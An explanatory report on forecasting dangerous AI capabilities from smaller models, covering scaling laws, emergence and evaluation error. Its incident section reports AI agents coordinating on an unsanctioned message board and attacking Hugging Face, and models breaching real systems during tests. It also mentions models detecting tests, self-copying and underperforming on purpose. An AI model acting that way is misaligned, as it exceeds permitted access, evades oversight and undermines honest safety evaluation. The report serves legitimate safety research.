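# Forecasting Dangerous AI Capabilities from Smaller Models

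## What it means to forecast a dangerous capability

Forecasting a dangerous AI capability means predicting, before a model exists or has been fully tested, whether it will be able to do something that could cause large-scale harm. The usual examples are serious cyberattacks and help with building biological weapons. AI developers want these forecasts because protections take time to prepare, and a company that discovers a danger only after training may have the model on its servers before its protections are ready. Forecasters extrapolate from measurements of existing models, most of which are smaller, older or weaker than the one in question.

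The concern centres on *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. Models lose this label as more capable ones appear, so a frontier model of 2023 counts as weak in 2026. This helps forecasting because researchers can study former frontier models at less risk.

A *dangerous capability* is a skill that could enable large-scale harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine kinds. Some are offensive, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or giving workable instructions for a weapon. Others would help an AI system escape human control, such as telling a test from real use or copying itself onto other computers. The paper uses "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do, and a capability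 forecast covers only the first.

Developers and regulators turn such worries into rules by setting a *capability threshold*, the level of a dangerous capability at which they require new protections. In *Declare and Justify*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) distinguish "red lines", beyond which development must stop, from "yellow lines", beyond which it may continue only with extreme caution. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies that rely on testing models against such thresholds. The forecaster's job is to estimate whether a future model will cross a threshold.

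### How developers train and measure a model

Developers train a modern language model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model works through an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor; Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The standard score for the stage is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first token that actually came, p₂ to the second and so on up to N tokens, then

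loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

A lower loss is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms, and one that always gives it one quarter has a loss of about 1.39. Some companies publish loss under the name log-perplexity.

The second stage, *post-training*, covers everything developers do to the model after pretraining. Its main part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that post-training teaches models to write code, solve science problems and behave as helpful assistants, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Kaplan regards that loss as a good way to forecast a model's strength at the end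 of pretraining, but skills learned in post-training have to be forecast another way.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Kaplan puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 under 10²⁶ FLOP. Models trained with equal compute may differ in ability because one developer has better algorithms or cleaner data. Forecasters therefore often use *effective compute*, which adjusts the raw count so that models with equal effective compute have equal expected ability. They estimate the adjustment from a measure of performance, so the result depends on which measure they choose.

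Researchers then measure what the finished model can do, usually with a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. They test dangerous skills with proxy tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer to retrieve a hidden string of characters, and rarely have the model attempt the harmful act itself. They assume that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the real one.

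A benchmark score also depends on *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The models tested could complete it only when allowed at least 30 million tokens of work, so a test with a lower limit would have missed this capability.

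### The trouble with testing at the frontier

The obvious way to learn whether a model is dangerous is to test it, but the model must already exist. Testers must also try to make it do the harmful act, often with its usual safeguards turned off, because safeguards hide the capability they want to measure.

Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed how this can go wrong. In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation on AI agents, models that act on a computer over many steps, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator that sent staff to OpenAI's premises, roughly 1,200 agents found one another on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and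 the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the safeguards because the evaluation was supposed to establish what the models could do and which protections they would need. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and Anthropic's pre-release testing had not anticipated the behaviour. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, so better containment is part of the remedy.

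Shevlane and colleagues had warned three years earlier that evaluations could themselves cause harm. In their extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself might end with the model doing so. They also compared some work that deliberately trains models to be dangerous, even for safety research, with "gain-of-function" experiments in virology, which give a virus new abilities to study them.

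The same 2023 paper contains an early statement of the alternative, which is to study weaker models that might give early warning before a frontier training run. These models come from previous training runs and from experiments leading up to the new one. The paper recommends that developers evaluate them, try to forecast the results of the planned run, and use the forecast in a risk assessment. If the outlook is bad enough, developers should delay the run, change the training method or train a smaller model instead. If they go ahead, they should repeat the tests at regular intervals during training. The paper also recommends tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can follow a skill as it approaches the danger level.

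The proposal also acknowledged that its method is weak in cases of *emergence*, where larger models have abilities that smaller ones seem to lack altogether. If a series of small models all score zero, a forecaster has very little to extrapolate from. In 2023 the proposal had almost no record of success. In November 2024, Barnett and Thiergart wrote that there were still no track records for forecasts of this kind, and they quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called predicting an untrained model's abilities "a fun guessing game".

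### Four directions of extrapolation

"Study the weaker models" covers at least four procedures, and the word "smaller" changes its meaning from one to the next.

A developer can train a *model family*, a series of models of different sizes made by the same recipe, and extrapolate from the small ones to a large one. Here "smaller" has its plainest sense: fewer internal parameters, less training data and less compute, with everything else held as constant as possible. The tool is a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that links size, data or compute to loss or performance. A common form is

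E = α × F^(−β),

where E is the error, F the training compute, and α and β are numbers that the researcher estimates from the small models. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope −β, which is easy to extend. If β is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts the error by about a fifth. The method changes one thing at a time, which makes its results comparatively clean. It also costs a lot, and real frontier models seldom follow last year's recipe exactly.

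A scaling law can predict a model's loss, but not which skills the model will have at that loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki adds that he does not know what they will be. Because this forecast doesn't name a danger, it would be of little help to a developer deciding between protections against hackers and protections against weapon-makers.

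Researchers outside the large companies usually cannot train their own series of models, so they fit one formula across models that many developers have already made. The result is an *observational scaling law*. "Smaller" in such a law has to mean lower in effective compute or in some general score of ability, because model size is a poor guide. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less total compute than its predecessor because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Size would also have been a poor guide in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI describes the internal model that drove it as comparable in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, so a forecaster who looked only at scale would have had no reason to single it out. Observational laws need no new training runs and draw on many models, but those models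 differ in many ways, and the formula treats most of the differences as noise.

Forecasters can also extrapolate from an easier skill to a harder one in the same models. The easier skill is a *precursor capability*, which researchers expect to appear before the dangerous one, giving warning of it. Barnett and Thiergart describe a procedure in which evaluators decide how a future system could cause harm, work out which abilities would have to come first, and design tests for those abilities. If a model passes, they halt development or deployment until precautions are in place. In their example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code. The procedure fails if the dangerous skill can appear without its supposed precursor, or if both appear between two rounds of testing.

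Last, a forecaster can plot the best score at each date and extend the line into the future, so that the "smaller" models are the older ones. This method doesn't require knowing how the models were trained, which companies disclose less and less, but it assumes that progress will keep its pace. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of general capability rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The break came around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to large-scale reinforcement learning, so a line drawn in March 2024 would have forecast subsequent capabilities too late. A sharper break followed in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The newest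 points on such a line may also be the least reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Practical forecasts tend to chain several of these steps. A developer might go from planned compute to expected loss, from loss to a benchmark score, and from the score to a judgement about real attacks. Each step adds its own error, and researchers can check the last step, from benchmark to real harm, least often.

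### Lower bounds and assumptions

Direct testing gives a firm lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that carries out an attack in a test has shown that it can, whether or not any theory of scaling holds. It gives no comparable upper bound, since a failure may reflect a small budget, a poor prompt or, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that underperforms on purpose. Testing also can't begin until the model exists, and by then thieves can try to steal its files and the model can act on any system it reaches.

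A forecast can be made earlier, from tests of a weaker model that can do less damage if a test goes wrong. But it is less certain, because it depends on assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm. Barnett and Thiergart list seven, including that evaluators have thought of the relevant threats, that they track everything that makes models better (architecture and data as well as compute), that the precursor capabilities are necessary for the dangerous one, and that a wide enough gap in compute separates the two. They concluded in 2024 that many of the assumptions behind AI evaluations could not be justified well, and that regulators should stop development where a developer cannot justify its own. One can accept their criticism of the assumptions without agreeing that development should stop. Direct tests also rest on some of these assumptions, especially that evaluators have adequately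 elicited the model's capabilities, so a developer who rejects forecasts on these grounds would still have to rely on some of them.

Flaws in the underlying tests also carry over into forecasts, where they sometimes grow. AISI points out that a fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks. Only the strongest models have a chance at those tasks, so a tight budget lowers their scores more than those of weak models. The fitted line is then too low and too flat, and the shortfall grows the further the line is extended. AISI found that larger budgets revealed faster progress at the frontier.

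A developer can use the two methods together. A forecast helps it decide how tightly to contain the first tests of a new model, and the tests then show how accurate the forecast was. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that there will be enough generations of models before the dangerous ones to build a convincing record this way. A partial substitute is the *backtest*, in which a researcher uses only older data to predict results that are already known.

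### The error that remains

Some of a forecast's error comes from having measured too little, and more measurement removes it. The rest is *irreducible error*, the part that remains however many smaller models a forecaster measures. Elementary statistics separates the two. Suppose that scores rise along a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and that individual models scatter around the line with a typical deviation σ. After measuring n small models, the expected squared error of a prediction for one new model is

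σ² × (1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / S),

where x₀ is the new model's position on the compute scale, x̄ the average position of the small models, and S the sum of their squared distances from that average. The second and third terms shrink as the forecaster adds models. The 1 stays, because the new model will have its own deviation from the line.

As an invented example, suppose σ is 5 percentage points on some benchmark, and a developer trains five models at 10²¹, 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP to predict the score of one at 10²⁶. The typical error is about 7.2 points. Training ten models at each size reduces it to 5.3, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 5. The error also grows with the distance to the target, and the original five models give an error of 9.6 points at 10²⁸ FLOP.

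The formula gives an optimistic estimate because it assumes that the line stays straight and that large models scatter around it no more than small ones do. If the line bends beyond the largest model measured, measuring more small models will neither reveal the bend nor reduce the resulting error, which the formula leaves out. Emergence, a change in training method or an unexpected gain from post-training could each cause such a bend.

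The method's usefulness depends on the size of that remaining error. Developers can allow for it with a *safety margin*, a distance kept between the most capable model they judge safe and the forecast threshold, but to set one they need some idea of how large the errors are and whether forecasts tend to be early or late. A forecast that puts the danger too early wastes a developer's time and money, while one that puts it too late leaves a dangerous model without protection. Judging the method therefore requires evidence of how close past forecasts came to what later models could do, how fast the error grew as forecasts extended further beyond the models they were based on, and whether they tended to be late. It also requires evidence of whether a method that predicts average scores well does equally well on the few skills that matter for safety, where data are scarcest and a sudden jump would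 do the most harm.

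## Training experiments: scaling curves from small models to large ones

The most controlled way to test a capability forecast is to train a family of models for the purpose, called a scaling ladder. Researchers fit a curve to the small models' results, then train a larger model with the same architecture, mixture of text and training algorithm settings, and compare its results with the prediction. If the forecast is wrong, the likely causes are noisy measurements, a badly chosen curve or a real change that begins at larger scale. A team with the budget for more training runs can usually tell these apart.

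### Predicting loss

Most ladders start with pretraining loss, because it changes smoothly and even a tiny model has one. The usual formula is

L(C) = c/C^γ + h,

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and c, γ and h are numbers that the team estimates from its small models. The term c/C^γ is the part of the loss that more training removes. The floor h, usually called the irreducible loss, is the part that stays, because text contains names, figures and turns of phrase that nothing before them determines. It is a property of the text, unrelated to the irreducible error of a forecast.

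Suppose a team measures losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64 at 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. These invented figures exactly fit a curve that falls toward a floor of 2.00. The loss above the floor is 1.00, then 0.80, then 0.64, so it shrinks by a fifth with each hundredfold increase in compute. If that pattern continues, the loss at 10²⁶ FLOP will be 2.41. If the team leaves out the floor and fits a straight line to the logarithm of loss against the logarithm of compute, it predicts 2.32 instead.

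A much larger gap of this kind appeared on Pythia, a public set of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a curve without h, fitted to the five smallest models, predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the largest. Adding h cut the average error on the held-out models from about 22% to 6% for one version of the training data and to 10% for the other. A forecast that puts the loss too low overestimates the future model's ability, and so predicts danger too early. The ordinary power law also predicted too low a loss in *InfoLaw* (2026), where researchers fitted it to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and extended it to 7 billion. But the error can also go the other way. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a law fitted to shorter runs overestimated the loss of every longer run by about 1%.

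Loss forecasts that include the floor have often been very accurate. OpenAI made the method famous in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the resulting curve closely predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code. Outsiders could not repeat the test because OpenAI disclosed neither the compute nor the training method.

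The Marin project, which publishes its models and training runs, later did something similar with Delphi, a series of models of increasing size. The team recorded its forecast before training the largest model (25 billion parameters, 10²³ FLOP). According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a hosted copy of the project's description of the model, the forecast took 1/300 of the run's compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss. The method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to models of particle jets, the sprays of debris from high-energy collisions, and then trained five larger models with up to 113 times the compute of the largest one in the fit. The law's predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

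Such results depend on how the team fits the curve. *Meta Models* (2026) gave several forecasting methods the same 81 small Delphi runs and scored them on seven larger ones. The Marin team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average. A standard formula with separate terms for model size and data was off by 0.149, and a neural network that other researchers had built for the purpose was off by 0.204. The best method, which trains a statistical model to correct the standard formula's errors, was off by only 0.009, but its error was about six times as large at 10²³ FLOP as at 10²¹. It also had an advantage over Marin's forecast because its developers already knew the larger runs' results. One remedy for the dependence on method is to report a range instead of a single curve. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) searches for the most extreme predictions that an acceptable fit to the same measurements allows.

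Poorly tuned small models can also distort a forecast. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model of 268 million. They varied how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they saw no law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. The law appeared at 64 and was accurate at 256. Small models were more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tunes too little will therefore tend to make its smallest models look worse than they are, which would make the curve too steep and the forecast too early.

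Even with tuning, the estimates of h varied widely when the researchers fitted the law repeatedly to separate samples, each based on 128 runs at four sizes. As a result, the curves agreed near the data and then spread apart. The curves extrapolated well across one order of magnitude in size, and the researchers advise against trusting them much further. Delphi's forecast went further, but its smallest models had 447 million parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest models in these fits.

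### From loss to a benchmark score

Even a very accurate loss forecast may not show which of two models is more capable. In one set of runs in *ArchSpace*, all final losses were within 1% of the lowest, but the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark score. To forecast a skill, a team needs a second curve that relates loss to task performance.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, built the standard demonstration. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, and fitted two formulas. One gives loss from compute and from the ratio of training tokens to parameters. The other gives the error rate on a set of tasks from the loss:

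error = ε − k × exp(−g × L),

with ε, k and g estimated from the data. The error rate starts near a ceiling ε, where the model is guessing, and drops ever faster as the loss falls. Chaining the formulas takes a planned amount of compute to an expected error rate.

The loss forecasts were within 0.7% for two large runs, one of which used 300 times as much compute as the fit. Forecasts of the average error rate over 17 tasks were within 0.05% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model and within 3.6% for a smaller model trained on far more text. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse, but their errors largely cancelled in the average. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending to a short description, the forecast missed the 6.9-billion-parameter model's error rate by 26%, 80% or 82% of its true value, depending on the training text. On OpenBookQA, the misses ranged from 2% to 17%.

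An average over 17 harmless tasks is of limited use to a developer who needs to forecast a model's skill at cyberattacks. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept only those on which at least one small model beat chance by 10 percentage points, so the average covers skills that small models had already begun to show. The second curve also depended heavily on the largest model in the fit. When they removed that model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, the error of the best forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Predicting task performance took roughly 1,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 100 for predicting loss.

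Performance on single tasks is hard to predict partly because of how researchers score it. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this for multiple-choice questions in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. To score such a question, researchers take the probability the model gives to the text of each listed answer, discard all other possible answers, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and mark the question correct if the right answer has the highest share.

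They followed each question through these steps and measured how closely its score tracked training compute. On a benchmark of school science questions, about 90% of the questions tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) when the score was the raw log-probability of the right answer. Only 40% did after rescaling, and fewer still once the result was turned into right or wrong. The correlation weakens because of the wrong answers. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 2%, but raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 0.8% to 3%, it has learned something about the right answer but now gets the question wrong. A forecaster would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, which the loss formula doesn't cover.

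Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested and sorted them by how performance changed as loss fell. Only 18 of them (39%) improved along a smooth and predictable line. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, scattered too widely, or jumped suddenly, which is the pattern at issue in the debate about emergence. Results also depended on the set-up. Two teams tested models trained on the same web text on Commonsense QA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. One found a clean trend and the other found a line that rose and fell, probably because of details such as how many answer choices they offered.

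The 39% is the share of tasks with a regular curve in one set of fairly small models, so it does not mean that 61% of forecasts fail. Some irregular curves would probably become regular over a wider range of models, as happened with the yes-or-no test BoolQ, which looked trendless in one study only because its models were too close together in loss. Still, with so many irregular curves, a forecaster needs to show that a particular skill scales regularly before extrapolating its curve. For a dangerous skill, that may be possible only after training models that have it.

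### Going straight from compute to accuracy

A forecaster can also leave loss out and fit accuracy to compute directly. The commonest curve for this is the logistic, an S-shape that starts near zero, climbs and levels off near 100%:

logit(accuracy) = β × log C + α,

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and α and β are numbers to estimate. The transformation stretches the S into a straight line, which a forecaster can extend.

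If a model family scores 2%, 5% and 12% on a test at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, its odds of success are about 0.020, 0.053 and 0.136. The best-fit line through the natural logarithms of these odds rises by 0.95 for each tenfold increase in compute, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. Extending the line to 10²⁶ FLOP gives odds of 0.91, or an accuracy of 48%, even though the highest measured score is 12%.

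The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the last score. If that score had been 10% instead of 12%, the same procedure would have forecast 38% at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a score of 14% would have raised the forecast to 56%. Errors of two points are common, since a 100-question test has a standard error of 3.2 points at an accuracy of 12%. The uncertainty looks larger when a developer asks how much compute it can use before a model crosses a capability threshold. If the threshold is 50% on this test, the line crosses it at about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That estimate falls to 6 × 10²⁵ with the higher last score and rises to 3.6 × 10²⁶ with the lower one, a sixfold range.

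The choice of curve matters even more. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, uses a different S-shaped curve, −log(accuracy) = A/C^a. Fitted to the same three scores, this formula passes within half a percentage point of each. At 10²⁶ FLOP it gives 31% instead of 48%, and it does not reach 50% until about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A forecaster cannot tell from the three scores which formula to believe.

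The Apple formula has a decent record where small models have a measurable skill. Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about two percentage points, though it was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Predicting accuracy directly from compute gave an average relative error of about 2%, compared with 6% to 7% for methods that first predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The researchers attribute the larger error to mistakes in the first step that grow in the second.

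This doesn't settle the choice between the two routes, because the test extended the curve less than sevenfold, against 20-fold for the task forecasts of Gadre and colleagues, and the direct fit used only runs that scored at least five points above chance. Loss gives a usable signal from the smallest model upward, and a forecaster can use other models to convert it into benchmark scores, as Marin did for Delphi with models from outside its ladder. A third option is to replace fixed formulas with a learned model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of public models and predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves. The network needs to see how accuracy has developed so far, so it is more useful for runs already under way than for planned ones.

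In its best-known forecast of a skill, OpenAI also predicted directly from compute. Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company recorded predictions of its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, based on models that had used at most a thousandth of its compute. The formula was close to Apple's and used the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems. Zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It grouped these problems by difficulty, and most of the forecasts came close. The exclusion tends to remove the hardest problems, where a larger model would show an ability that the smaller ones seemed to lack.

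The same report includes a task on which extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong trend. On some tasks larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains OpenAI's example, hindsight neglect, in which the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad one even if the bettor happens to win. But in all the worked examples that the model sees first, good bets win and bad ones lose, so a model can learn to look at the outcome and ignore the odds. OpenAI's earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered well. A forecaster with only the earlier models would have predicted a further decline, and if the skill had been a dangerous one, would have underestimated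 the danger.

### Small models that score near zero

Small models often score close to zero on hard tests, so their scores barely constrain a logistic curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from AIME, a competition mathematics exam. A curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score of nearly 100% for the largest, which actually scored 12%.

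Their solution is to make the test easier by degrees. They show the model part of a worked solution, either its opening portion or the whole text with some words hidden, and vary the portion from nothing to all of it. They also tried letting a stronger model that has the solution influence each word the tested model writes. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and more help acts much like more compute. So they fit one formula to both:

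accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ × C + β₂ × H + β₃)).

Here C is the logarithm of compute (or of model size), H is the amount of help, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve. A and B are the highest and lowest scores the curve approaches, and F is the floor at which weak models stay until they begin to improve. A small model that scores nothing unaided may score 20% when given half the solution, and scores like these determine the shape of the surface. The forecast for a large model is the value of the formula at H = 0, which is the original test without help.

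On Delphi, the method used models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, with help from a stronger model, to predict the 10²³ FLOP model's score on GSM8K (25.9%) to within three points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. A developer relying on that curve would have expected the skill to appear later than it did. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3, and combining the two kinds of partial solution predicted better than the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons.

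Some of this accuracy depended on extra work that a hurried developer might skip. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained several copies of most Delphi models, identical except for their random starting points, and averaged them. With only the original copies, the average error of the forecasts that used a stronger model rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Beyond a tenfold extrapolation on Delphi, forecasts from one kind of partial solution were far too high and forecasts from the other were far too low, and only the average of the two was accurate. The main results also exclude any combination of family and test where every model scored zero, since predicting another zero would be trivial. These cases matter for safety forecasts, though, because the next model might not score zero.

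### No published ladder for a hazardous skill

Apart from the physicists' one, all the ladders here measured text prediction, general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or ordinary programming. None was used to forecast hacking, weapons knowledge or any other dangerous capability. Van Adrichem and colleagues write that their method could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which such capabilities appear, but they leave testing it on safety evaluations for future work. A company may have privately run a ladder for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have the models and computing power to do so, and neither would have much reason to publish a curve showing how much compute a model needs to become good at breaking into networks.

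The absence of published results on dangerous skills is not evidence that the method fails on them, but it means nobody outside the companies knows how large its errors are there. The errors are probably larger than the two to five points in the best published results, because those come from tests of short problems with clear answers, while dangerous skills often show up in long tasks with tools. Post-training adds uncertainty. Gadre and colleagues and Krajewski and colleagues both say they did not study it. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast scores for four post-trained families, but they went from smaller to larger models within each family and did not ask what further post-training would add. Forecasting the course of post-training itself looks harder. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, found that even when shown the first fifth of a run, forecasters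 did much worse at predicting reinforcement learning rewards than at predicting loss.

The public ladders are also too short. Delphi's largest model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, solves about a quarter of a set of grade-school maths problems, far below the ability needed for a serious cyberattack. The strongest current models may have used hundreds of times as much compute. To build a ladder that reaches dangerous capabilities, outsiders would have to train several near-frontier models, and the largest would be dangerous themselves. Testing would add to the cost. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at AISI's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000. Measuring a 12% success rate with a standard error of two points takes about 260 attempts, so at those prices testing a single model would cost around $800,000 to $1.3 million. Smaller models are cheaper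 to run, but they succeed less often, and measuring a lower success rate with the same relative precision takes more attempts.

Hints could reduce the number of attempts needed by raising the success rate to a level that is easier to measure, but they require a worked solution for every problem. These take little effort to produce for a mathematics exam, but for a test of weapon-making it means writing complete, correct instructions and showing them piece by piece to a series of models.

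## Theory: why some abilities appear suddenly

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as models grow, but some benchmark scores stay at chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of examples of this pattern, known as emergence, and argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict them. If the same is true of dangerous abilities, scaling curves would not warn developers before those abilities appear.

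"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" takes many of its examples from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. On the arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the redesign, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

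The compute at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and small differences in architecture might explain this, though nobody had tested each difference separately.

### Smooth progress and all-or-nothing scores

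Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. On an arithmetic question, exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For long answers, even if p rises gradually with model size, p^L stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises sharply.

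The same arithmetic applies to any task that requires several steps in a row, such as a cyberattack in which each stage depends on the one before:

| Success rate on each step | Task of 10 steps | Task of 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 21.5% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 74.0% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 70% to 90% raises success on the ten-step task from 3% to 35%. Raising it another nine points, to 99%, raises success on the task to 90%. Steady improvement on the steps therefore produces a late, steep rise on the task, and the rise is later and steeper for longer tasks. Small tests make the rise look even more abrupt. A model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes the ten-step task 0.6% of the time, so it has a 55% chance of failing all of 100 attempts.

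To test this explanation, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took the answers that GPT-3 models had given to multiplication and addition problems and rescored them by counting wrong tokens. The jump disappeared, and performance improved smoothly with size. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance under exact-match scoring. These models had appeared to score zero because the shorter test could not measure such low accuracy. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also created a jump where nobody had reported one, by giving an image classifier credit only when it labelled several images in a row correctly.

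Scoring the steps separately makes the jump easier to forecast. Suppose that three models of increasing size succeed on 60%, 70% and 80% of steps. If the trend continues, the next model will succeed on 90% of steps, and therefore on 35% of attempts at the ten-step task. A logistic curve fitted to the three whole-task scores gives almost the same forecast but requires far more attempts, about 1,500 to measure the lowest score (0.6%) to within a third of its value.

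The calculation assumes that steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. If a model learns to notice a failed step and retry it once, its success rate per step rises from 70% to 91%, which raises its success rate on the ten-step task from 3% to 39%. A forecaster who measured only first tries would see no change in the success rate per step and would miss the jump.

Compounding also doesn't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the model gives a single short answer. Wei and colleagues had raised this point before the reply appeared, acknowledging that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains but noting that classification tasks jump too. A threshold can explain some of these jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, models a right-or-wrong score as the probability that an underlying continuous score exceeds a cut-off.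 Suppose the smallest model's underlying score averages one point below the cut-off, with a standard deviation of half a point across questions, and the average rises by one point with each tenfold increase in compute. The smallest model then gets about 2% of questions right, a model with ten times the compute gets 50%, and one with a hundred times the compute gets 98%.

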